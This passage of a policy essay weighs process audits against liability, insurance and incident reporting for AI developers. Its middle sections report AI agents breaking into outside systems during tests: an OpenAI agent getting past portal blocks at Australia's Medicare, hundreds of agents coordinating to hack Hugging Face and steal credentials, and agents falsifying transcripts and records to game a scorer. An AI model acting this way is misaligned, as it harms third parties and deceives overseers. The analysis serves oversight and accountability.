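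The compulsory track would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, which companies are least likely to disclose voluntarily. Congress would probably have to pass a law setting the reporting threshold and deadline. CSIS also wants the law to protect these reports from freedom-of-information requests and from discovery in lawsuits, so that companies can write frankly about what went wrong. Injured people could not use the reports in court, though they might still obtain the underlying logs. The company's auditor would not see the reports either, unless the law allowed the authority to share them.

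## The case for checking procedure before harm occurs

Lawsuits, insurance claims and most of the incident reports that AI laws require come after somebody has suffered a loss. A process auditor can find a missing safeguard before anyone is hurt. This matters most when the harm is irreversible. If thieves copy a model's weights, no court can ensure that every copy is deleted, so it is more useful to learn before the theft that 300 employees can download the weights.

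*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that anyone can copy software without limit, so harmful uses can spread faster than society's defenses. Its author, Dean Ball, was then a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813. He also points out that developers update their models almost weekly, so he would regulate the company, including its research practices and internal processes, and not each model. Unlike a test result, which describes one version, a rule about who tests new versions also covers future ones.

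Some safeguards also produce no outcome data until an emergency. If a developer has a plan for shutting down a model but has never needed it, nobody can judge the plan from the developer's record of harm. An auditor can, however, ask the staff to carry out the plan on a test system and time them.

### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) is the classic comparison of liability with regulation, by which Shavell means making companies take specified precautions whether or not anyone has been hurt. He thought the choice should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

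Shavell's example of a risk that suits liability is a man chopping down a tree beside his neighbor's garage. The man knows more about the tree than any official, he can probably pay for a garage, and the neighbor will know whom to sue. Liability suits nuclear accidents and asbestos exposure less well, because the losses can exceed everything the responsible company owns, the illness may appear decades later, and a patient with lung cancer may not know whether to blame his workplace.

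In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), he put the comparison into mathematical form. A company that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing an accident with harm h. Society does best if the company minimizes x + p(x)h. Under liability alone, the company instead minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the probability that victims sue and y is the company's assets. If the harm would be $100,000, the company has $60,000 and victims sue half the time, it takes as much care as if the harm were $30,000.

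A regulator can require more care than that, but in the model it does not know how much harm each company could do. The best single standard is therefore the one that suits the average company, which makes safer companies spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 in harm, depending on the company, and a company that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−x/10). The ideal spending on care ranges from about $69 for the safest company to $92 for the most dangerous. A regulator acting alone would require every company to spend $86.12.

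| Company's assets | Chance that victims sue | Better method if used alone | Best required spending if companies are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, the combination works better than either method alone. The standard can be low because the prospect of paying damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. In the last row, companies expect to pay so little in damages that none would exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing.

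Shavell's standard applies to care, meaning spending that makes accidents less likely. A process audit fits the model only if the procedures it checks reduce accidents. A company that spent its $86.12 on signatures would pass the audit and have just as many accidents as before.

### Applying them to a frontier developer

The strongest consideration in favor of liability is that developers understand their models better than officials do. But their advantage is smaller than the tree owner's because, as Ball notes, researchers do not fully understand how these systems work. Officials may also know things that developers do not. A government biologist with access to secret intelligence might know which step in making a weapon most terrorists fail at, and therefore which of a model's answers would be most dangerous.

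Shavell extended his model to cover private information of this kind. With $80,000 of assets and a 90 percent chance of suit, the best standard is $70 if companies judge the danger correctly. It rises to $81 if the regulator knows that an accident would cost $10,000 more than companies expect. If it would cost $10,000 less, the regulator should leave the matter to liability. A single standard also causes less harm when companies are alike, and the few frontier developers probably resemble one another more than tree owners do. SB 53 lets each developer write its own standard, which avoids the problem of a uniform one but replaces the regulator's judgment with the developer's.

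One reason to check procedure before harm occurs is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm afterwards. The largest developers could probably pay for a $1 billion accident, the damage threshold in SB 53, but not for the trillion-dollar catastrophe in Weil's example. Much of a developer's value also depends on investors' hopes for its future, which a catastrophe would reduce just when victims were claiming compensation. Trout reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay in full. An official can order a company to secure its model weights beforehand, however little money it has.

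Developers may escape suit for many AI harms, which strengthens the case for checking procedure beforehand. As Schwarcz and Wolff pointed out, victims of a crime may never learn that AI was involved, but an auditor can still check whether the developer looks for misuse. Customers who do know what happened can still find it hard to sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal service providers that limit their liability by contract, and customers who would need costly experts to prove that an opaque system caused their loss.

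The cost of suing matters even when the facts are clear. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes a harm that is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit and could be prevented for a hundredth of the loss. In the invented example of the agent that deletes files, suppose a customer loses files worth $15,000, a lawsuit costs $20,000, and a $150 change would have saved the files. The customer does not sue, so the company has no legal reason to spend the $150.

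Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But litigation is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If ten frontier developers each paid $2 million for an annual audit, the total would be $20 million, which is small compared with the harms in question. The same audit for 10,000 deployers would cost $20 billion, and most of them could do only modest damage. The case for compulsory audits is therefore much stronger for frontier developers than for companies like the one in the invented example.

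Ball would make oversight voluntary. Competing private bodies would certify developers, as in the first version of SB 813, and certification would protect a developer from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models. This protection would give up part of the benefit of combining regulation with liability. Without liability, the regulator in the first row of Shavell's example would have to raise the standard from $70 to $86.12, and the most dangerous companies would still take too little care. Ball's proposal would remove only some liability, since developers could still be liable for harm that did not come from a customer's misuse.

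### Random inspections in California

It is hard to tell whether inspections work, because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Accidents there would probably have become less frequent anyway, since an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. However, California's Division of Occupational Safety and Health randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection.

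In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen, and compared how the two groups changed over time. Levine, an economist at Berkeley, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs than the others, and that he and his colleagues had found no reduction in employment, wages, sales or credit ratings (Levine, 2012).

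The inspected firms had about 9 percent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injuries cost 26 percent less in total. The average injury therefore cost about 19 percent less, which suggests that inspections prevented some serious injuries as well as minor ones. Because the state chose the inspected workplaces at random, this is good evidence that the inspections caused the improvement. But it concerns familiar dangers, such as unguarded machinery, that inspectors knew how to recognize.

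### Accredited hospitals

American hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, must pass an inspection. They can have a state agency do it or pay a private accrediting organization. About three quarters choose accreditation, and the Joint Commission has more than 80 percent of that market.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had state inspections. The study used records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for the hospitals' size, location and teaching status.

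| Outcome after adjustment | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only two differences met the statistical thresholds the researchers had set beforehand. One was in medical readmissions, and the other was in patients' ratings, which favored the state-inspected hospitals. The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, but the threshold was 0.0125 because they were testing four main outcomes. They also found no consistent difference between the Joint Commission's hospitals and those of other accreditors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 comparison of the Joint Commission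 with its competitor DNV, reports one significant difference in 24 outcomes, about what chance alone would produce.

Defenders of accreditation objected strongly. The American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) points out that 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds. Large hospitals take the sickest patients, and billing records do not show how sick they were. The column also argues that a gap of 0.4 percentage points among more than 3 million patients amounts to 12,000 fewer deaths. A gap that size matters, but it supports accreditation only if accreditation caused it. Lam and colleagues note that hospitals with more money are probably more likely to seek accreditation, which would make accreditation look better than it is.

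Other research is more favorable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes with accreditation and five that did not. The studies that reported lower death rates covered only two programs, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's, and some of them compared hospitals that met more of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer. Well-run hospitals may both meet more standards and have lower death rates. Accreditation may therefore help somewhat, but a patient choosing between an accredited hospital and a state-inspected one learns very little from the accreditation.

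### Why the two results differ

The results differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Levine and colleagues compared inspection with no inspection, whereas Lam and colleagues compared two kinds of inspection. State inspectors visit every year, and the Joint Commission every 18 to 36 months. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a summary from a federal patient-safety website, suggests that the two kinds have become more alike. The hospital results therefore don't show whether hospitals would be more dangerous without inspections.

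The inspectors also look at different things. A safety inspector who finds an unguarded saw can order the owner to fit a guard, which keeps fingers away from the blade. According to Lam and colleagues, hospital surveyors focus more on structure and process, such as whether a hospital has the right staff and policies, than on whether patients recover. A policy affects patients only through many people's decisions, and a patient may die of the illness anyway. Hospitals also pay their accreditors, while the state's safety inspectors do not depend on fees from employers. Neither study tested whether payment matters.

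Lam and colleagues also cite Barnett and colleagues, who found that patients admitted during the week of an unannounced Joint Commission visit were less likely to die. Afterwards the death rate returned to its previous level. Hospital staff were apparently able to give better care, and did so while they were being observed.

An AI auditor can verify that a committee approved each release, as a hospital surveyor might. The auditor can also try to make an AI agent delete a file without asking for confirmation, much as a workplace inspector might check the guard on a saw. Illinois's compulsory audits, for which the developer hires the auditor, will resemble hospital accreditation more than workplace inspection unless auditors test the safeguards directly.

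### When outcome measures become paperwork

Defenders of process checks can also argue that outcome measures decay the same way procedures do. Once regulators or insurers judge companies by their incident rates, managers have a reason to improve the rate, and Power's account of staff putting their effort into the record also applies to incident records.

This can happen with hospital death rates. Analysts adjust them for the illnesses that staff record, and Medicare uses such data to rank hospitals and decide payments. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients die, and the formula predicts 100 deaths from their diagnoses. If staff start recording more secondary illnesses, the formula might predict 125. The hospital's death rate would then appear 20 percent lower than expected, although the same number of patients died.

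The invented company could do something similar. Its agent deletes files in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. If the company counted each folder the agent opened as a separate task, and the agent opened four on average, the reported rate would fall to 1 in 40,000. Staff could also code deletions as "low severity" when a backup existed, or as "user error" because the customer had given two folders almost the same name. An auditor who checked only that every form was complete and on time would miss all of this.

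The reply is that a real event is harder to fake than a document. A company can write a testing policy and sign the records by itself, but a customer whose files are deleted knows they are gone. Lam and colleagues took dates of death from Medicare records and counted deaths at home as well as in the hospital, so a hospital could not improve its count by sending dying patients home. It could influence only the adjustment, which relied on its own staff's coding.

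Companies can still leave events out of their reports, but they can hide a loss completely only if the injured person does not notice it or does not tell anyone. Auditors should therefore prefer counts from customers, insurers or public records, and should check who chose the severity codes and what the company counted as a task. Outside reports offer the least protection for near misses inside a laboratory. If a model tries and fails to evade its monitoring during an internal test, only the developer's staff know, and they could soften the report or not write one.

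## Do reports, lawsuits and claims record what AI systems did?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organizations' computer systems without permission while their developers were testing them. The best evidence was therefore in the developers' own logs, and outsiders depended on the developers to search those logs and disclose what they found.

| Systems entered | Date of the event | Date discovered | Date disclosed | Who revealed it |
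|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US) | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 10 September to the agency that runs the portal, 24 September to the public | OpenAI told the agency; the prime minister told the public |
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by OpenAI agents | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (whose agents they were) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
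| Three organizations, by Anthropic's Claude models | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Three companies, by Google's Gemini | May | By September | By September | Press reports |

The Medicare dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The Hugging Face dates come from the two companies' own accounts.

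Much less is public about the other two cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports Anthropic's statement that three Claude models had entered real organizations during misconfigured tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says the tests began in April and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. For Google, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian local news report, gives the month and the number of companies but not their names. It also calls the Google case the first of its kind, although Anthropic's tests began a month earlier. An auditor could learn almost nothing about the failed controls from these reports.

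### An intrusion that the agency missed

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get unpublished data from one government health institute, the agent turned to a website where Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said that blocks on the site kept telling the agent "no". The agent got in anyway and read both internal and public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

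Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it when, after the Hugging Face attack, it searched billions of old test and training runs for misbehavior. It had documented the event by 12 August but did not write to the agency until 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the intrusion. California allows 15 days for reporting the incidents its law covers. OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it had spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts". During the same weeks it finished and published a long account of the Hugging Face attack.

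OpenAI sent its notice of a "security vulnerability" to Services Australia's mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff check the mailbox daily but did not find the email for almost 36 hours. They began to validate it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on the fifth day. The prime minister's office heard about it on the ninth. Marles had already met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a week before the company formally notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

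A process audit had flagged part of this problem two years earlier. In June 2024 ANAO, Australia's national audit office, judged the agency's handling of cyber incidents only partly effective. The agency had set no timeframe for assessing and escalating alerts, and it had not documented how it would look for vulnerabilities. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it. The audit did not identify the flaw in the portal, and ANAO deliberately left technical detail out of the published version to avoid helping attackers. But the audit correctly described a slow response before anyone had a reason to complain, which counts in favor of process audits. The response was evidently still slow in September 2026, despite the recommendations.

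A court or an insurer would probably have learned less than the auditors did. The agency lost some staff time, and the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected website. Few governments would sue over losses that small.

There was no police investigation either. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police did not open one because nobody had formally reported a crime. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but the police's reason for not investigating does not establish that, and in September Marles thought the incident did raise the question. There would be no prosecutions to count whether or not the law had been broken.

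### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have raised the alarm itself. Three days after the attack ended, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its production network and taken credentials and internal data. It had also told the police. It did not know which model was responsible and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. In fact, most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model. If OpenAI had said nothing, a public database might have recorded a criminal's attack with a stolen or free model, and an auditor would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whose controls had failed.

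According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, where agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. Investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident the next day, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

Three days after the first announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) listed the questions still open, including which models were involved, what task they had been given and what they had accessed. OpenAI answered most of them in the technical report it published on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the damage. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private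 code repositories. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service that OpenAI did not name. Inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

OpenAI had seen several near misses beforehand. In late May an internal team noticed that agents meant to work alone were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the same message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The company repaired it and resumed the tests. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the messages. OpenAI conceded in its report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

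Each observation was accurate but incomplete, and nobody connected them. A duty to report only serious harm would not have helped, because nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed before July. An auditor who had asked to see every case of an agent breaking its isolation might have noticed the pattern in June, if the company had logged the May observation where she could find it.

California's SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report the break-in only if it fell under the act's rule about deceptive models. Some agents altered records of their own work to mislead the program that scored them, but OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The act exempts such reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the company filed one.

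### The outside investigation

OpenAI let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the attack at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

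The investigation produced evidence that no victim could have supplied. The agents were taking a test with many impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also found that an earlier training run had rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions. An auditor could check for both problems by asking how many tasks in a test have no known solution and by sampling the behavior that training rewards.

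OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI calls the agents' search for solutions online a primary driver. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, and less an attempt to steal answers. If METR is right, keeping answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

METR's independence was limited. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, before the break-in to its own cluster. METR did not examine how the company had handled the warnings or what it planned to change. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the report. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. When they pointed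 out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice and supplied more.

They also admit to a conflict that affects anyone who depends on a company's consent. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and say this influenced some judgment calls during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has since asked for independent investigators to have broad access, including to the models and training data, after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

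The logs were not fully reliable either, as METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Companies that keep the activity logs Ezell and colleagues recommend therefore also need a copy that the agents cannot change. METR's researchers also had too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

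### What OpenAI changed

In its first disclosure, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure, even though they would slow research. It later quarantined the research model's weights, delayed large training runs and tightened the isolation of its tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new protections add about 20 percent to the computing cost of parts of training, and that outside experts estimate the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million.

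It is harder to say how much of this the attack caused. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company was also preparing for Astra, a more capable model that it thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes both the attack and the preparations for Astra as background to OpenAI's decision to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July. The framework is the kind of document that SB 53 requires, so real events may have led a company to revise a procedure and not just repair a system.

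Lawyers became involved before the technical report was published. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena the week it came out, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. These inquiries may eventually reveal more about what managers knew in June, since METR did not examine that question and OpenAI chose what to publish about it.

### What public databases capture

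Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database listed 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 55 percent increase could come from heavier use of AI or more press attention, as with the database's figures for self-driving cars.

Events inside laboratories are especially likely to be missing. METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten of its own evaluation runs. The two counts use different definitions, so they should not be added to each other or to the database's total.

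Sometimes an incident becomes public because of who suffered it. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that made a user's computer unusable in 2024. The user, Buck Shlegeris, runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research and described the accident on social media. Someone with no interest in AI safety might have had the computer repaired without publicizing what happened.

Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing old runs, and ITPro reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other instances of misbehavior shortly before the news broke. Suppose the invented company, whose agent deletes 240 customers' files a year, searches its logs and reports 220 deletions. A rival with the same agent and the same traffic relies on complaints and reports 96. An insurer or a journalist who ranked the two by reported incidents would think the first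 company was more than twice as dangerous. That would give the first company a reason to stop searching.

### Injuries missing from the record

Official counts can fall far short even when the law requires companies to keep records, as workplace injuries in the United States show. Employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid, and the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys these records every year. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) matched the survey's Michigan cases for 1999 to 2001 with workers' compensation claims and other state records. The national system had missed 61 percent of the injuries and illnesses that appeared in any of the records. The estimate rose to as much as 68 percent after allowing for cases that no record contained.

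Researchers have estimated the number of unrecorded cases with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that one list contains 100 injuries, another contains 50, and 25 injuries appear on both. The first list includes half of the cases on the second, so if the lists are independent, it probably includes about half of all cases, and the true total is about 200. Researchers could in principle compare AI incident reports, lawsuits and insurance claims in the same way.

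The method requires independent lists, though, and those for AI are probably not independent. In the invented example, 96 customers complained and 12 claimed compensation. All 12 claimants had complained first, so the complaints appear to include every case, and the method estimates 96 cases when there were really 240. Lawyers who learn of AI accidents from newspapers, and reporters who learn of them from court filings, would cause the same kind of error.

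Some injuries are missing from the records because of pressure on the people who report them. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed doctors and nurses who treat injured workers. More than a third said that company officials or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded. In a study of three industrial plants, Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) found that 30 percent of workers had missed work or had their duties restricted in the previous year because of a work-related ailment, but fewer than 5 percent had officially reported one. Workers feared reprisals, and managers aiming for zero reported injuries had made reporting harder, perhaps unintentionally.

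Insurers can add to this pressure by raising premiums after claims. In the earlier example of experience rating, the insurer expected 12 claims a year from the invented company and gave three years of its record a weight of 0.42. If the insurer counts claims without regard to their size, one extra claim raises the yearly forecast by about 0.14 claims and the premium by about $3,500. Over the three years that the claim stays on the record, the company pays about $10,500 more. It would still file a $15,000 claim, but it would save money by settling an $8,000 claim itself, and the insurer would never hear about the fault that led to the smaller claim.

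A fall in claims can mean fewer accidents or fewer people claiming. A business can avoid a claim by paying a customer directly, which does the customer no harm. A factory can also avoid one by discouraging an injured worker from seeing a doctor, which leaves the worker worse off. Both records improve in the same way.

### Investigations run by lawyers

Companies also control how much anyone writes down after an accident. In American law, a client's confidential communications with a lawyer are privileged, so an opponent in a lawsuit usually cannot obtain them. Similar protection covers documents that a company prepares because it expects to be sued. After a cyberattack, a company therefore often has its lawyers hire the technical investigators.

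Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about this practice for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited the investigators' direct contact with the client's staff and kept the findings from most of the company. Insurers often could not see the findings either, which helps explain the gaps in claims data that Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

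Court decisions give companies a reason to limit who sees their incident reports. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its 2019 data breach. The bank had argued that its lawyers commissioned the report for litigation. But the investigator already worked for the bank, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the next client should show its report to fewer people, and auditors would be easy to exclude.

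The invented company's managers would have the same reason not to write down that 500 test tasks are too few to detect such a rare fault, even though their auditor needs to know this most.

### When a report becomes evidence

A reporting law requires a company to state promptly and frankly what went wrong, which is also what an injured person tries to prove in a negligence case. OpenAI's admission that early signals could have led to a faster response is useful to safety researchers, but a lawyer for one of the affected companies could read it to a jury as evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

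OpenAI published the admission anyway, in the same week as the subpoena from Alabama, so liability does not always silence companies. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, OpenAI had already accepted responsibility, and the industry was demanding details. Only OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion, which took much longer to become public. OpenAI attributes that delay to checking facts, and no evidence shows that fear of lawsuits played a part.

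Suppose a company finds an incident nobody else knows about, and reporting it would add $5 million to the damages the company expects to pay. If it stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that the incident comes out anyway, and the company then pays the $5 million plus a $1 million fine, the most that SB 53 allows for a violation. Silence therefore costs $600,000 on average. A company that cared only about money would not report the incident unless the fine exceeded $45 million.

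Companies have more reason to report an incident when it is more likely to be discovered anyway. Employees can tell regulators or the press, and SB 53 protects those who do so in some circumstances. At a 50 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is $3 million, and a fine of just over $5 million would make reporting cheaper. The chance is higher still when victims can detect intrusions, as Hugging Face did. Reputation is another reason to report, because customers may forgive an accident more readily than a cover-up.

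### Protection for companies that report

The alternative to larger fines is to make reporting cheaper. If legal immunity cut the cost of a prompt report from $5 million to $100,000, the company in the example would report even with a 10 percent chance of discovery and a $1 million fine. But the people it injured would lose almost all their compensation, and companies would have less reason to prevent the accidents they expected to report.

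Confidentiality, which CSIS wants for reports of severe incidents, is a milder form of protection. Congress gave hospitals a version of it in 2005. A hospital that sends its analysis of a medical error to a certified patient-safety organization can keep that analysis out of court, but the patient can still obtain the medical records. In the example, suppose protecting the analysis but not the facts cut the cost of reporting to $2 million. The fine would still have to exceed $15 million if the chance of discovery were 10 percent, but the existing $1 million fine would be enough if the chance were 50 percent.

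In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled against a hospital that had tried to use the protection to withhold incident reports that state law already required it to keep. An AI law with the same structure would need to prevent developers from labeling ordinary engineering records as analysis. Otherwise injured people could get fewer documents than before the law existed, and so could auditors unless the law gave them access.

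Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person cannot use a safety improvement that a company made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. The invented company can therefore make its agent ask for confirmation before deleting files without conceding that it should have done so earlier. The rule does not generally protect the investigation that identified the improvement, so explaining the change carries more legal risk than making it.

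The penalty-free database in India's guidelines should bring in incident reports that companies would hide from a regulator that could fine them. This works best for near misses, since no victim is waiting for compensation. When someone has been hurt, removing official penalties doesn't help much unless the law also deals with lawsuits. In the example, most of the cost of reporting comes from damages. A regulator that never punishes anyone also has no remedy against a company that files nothing.

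Australia plans a new regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that do not rapidly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents or allow independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics adds that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, however, that the 18 recommendations the government accepted in November create no reporting duty and set no start date.

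One of those recommendations would sharpen the conflict by making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its AI model. A developer that promptly reported an intrusion, along with the warnings it had missed, could give prosecutors much of their evidence. The government would have to decide whether protection for timely reports covers this offense. If it does, a reckless company could avoid prosecution by reporting quickly, but otherwise companies would take the greatest legal risk when they reported the most serious incidents.

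OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they support a duty to report incidents involving agents, according to the Romanian news article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*. They may have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one. While reporting is voluntary, a developer that reports its incidents looks worse than a competitor that doesn't, and a duty that applies to both removes some of that disadvantage. This works only if the regulator can find out what the competitor left out, which requires access to logs. The National Transportation Safety Board has a legal right to the evidence in air accidents and does not need the airline's invitation. Federal law keeps the board's own conclusions out of damages suits, but courts can still admit its investigators' factual findings.

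## Does paying for harm make firms safer?

An accurate report, verdict or insurance claim prevents future harm only if the company changes how it works in response. There is little evidence on whether AI companies do this. OpenAI tightened its testing controls after the attack on Hugging Face, but it was also preparing to release a more dangerous model, so nobody can say how much the attack contributed. Economists have better evidence from fuel tanks, cars, factories and hospitals, where the rules about who pays for harm changed in some places and not in others, or at different times, and researchers could compare what happened next.

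### Leaking fuel tanks

In the late 1980s new federal rules required gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that paid for cleanup and for damage to neighbors. Owners paid an annual fee, typically about $100 per tank, that was the same for a new fiberglass tank and an old steel one and did not rise after a leak. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

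Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether prices that reflect risk prevent accidents. Private premiums depended mainly on a tank's age, material and construction. On one large insurer's 2004 price list, a new double-walled tank cost as little as $185 a year to insure, and a single-walled tank more than 35 years old cost $1,850. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums. Spending the money a year sooner cost roughly $2,700, mostly in interest, so early replacement paid for itself under private insurance, whereas under a public fund it saved the owner nothing.

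| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (public fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (public fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

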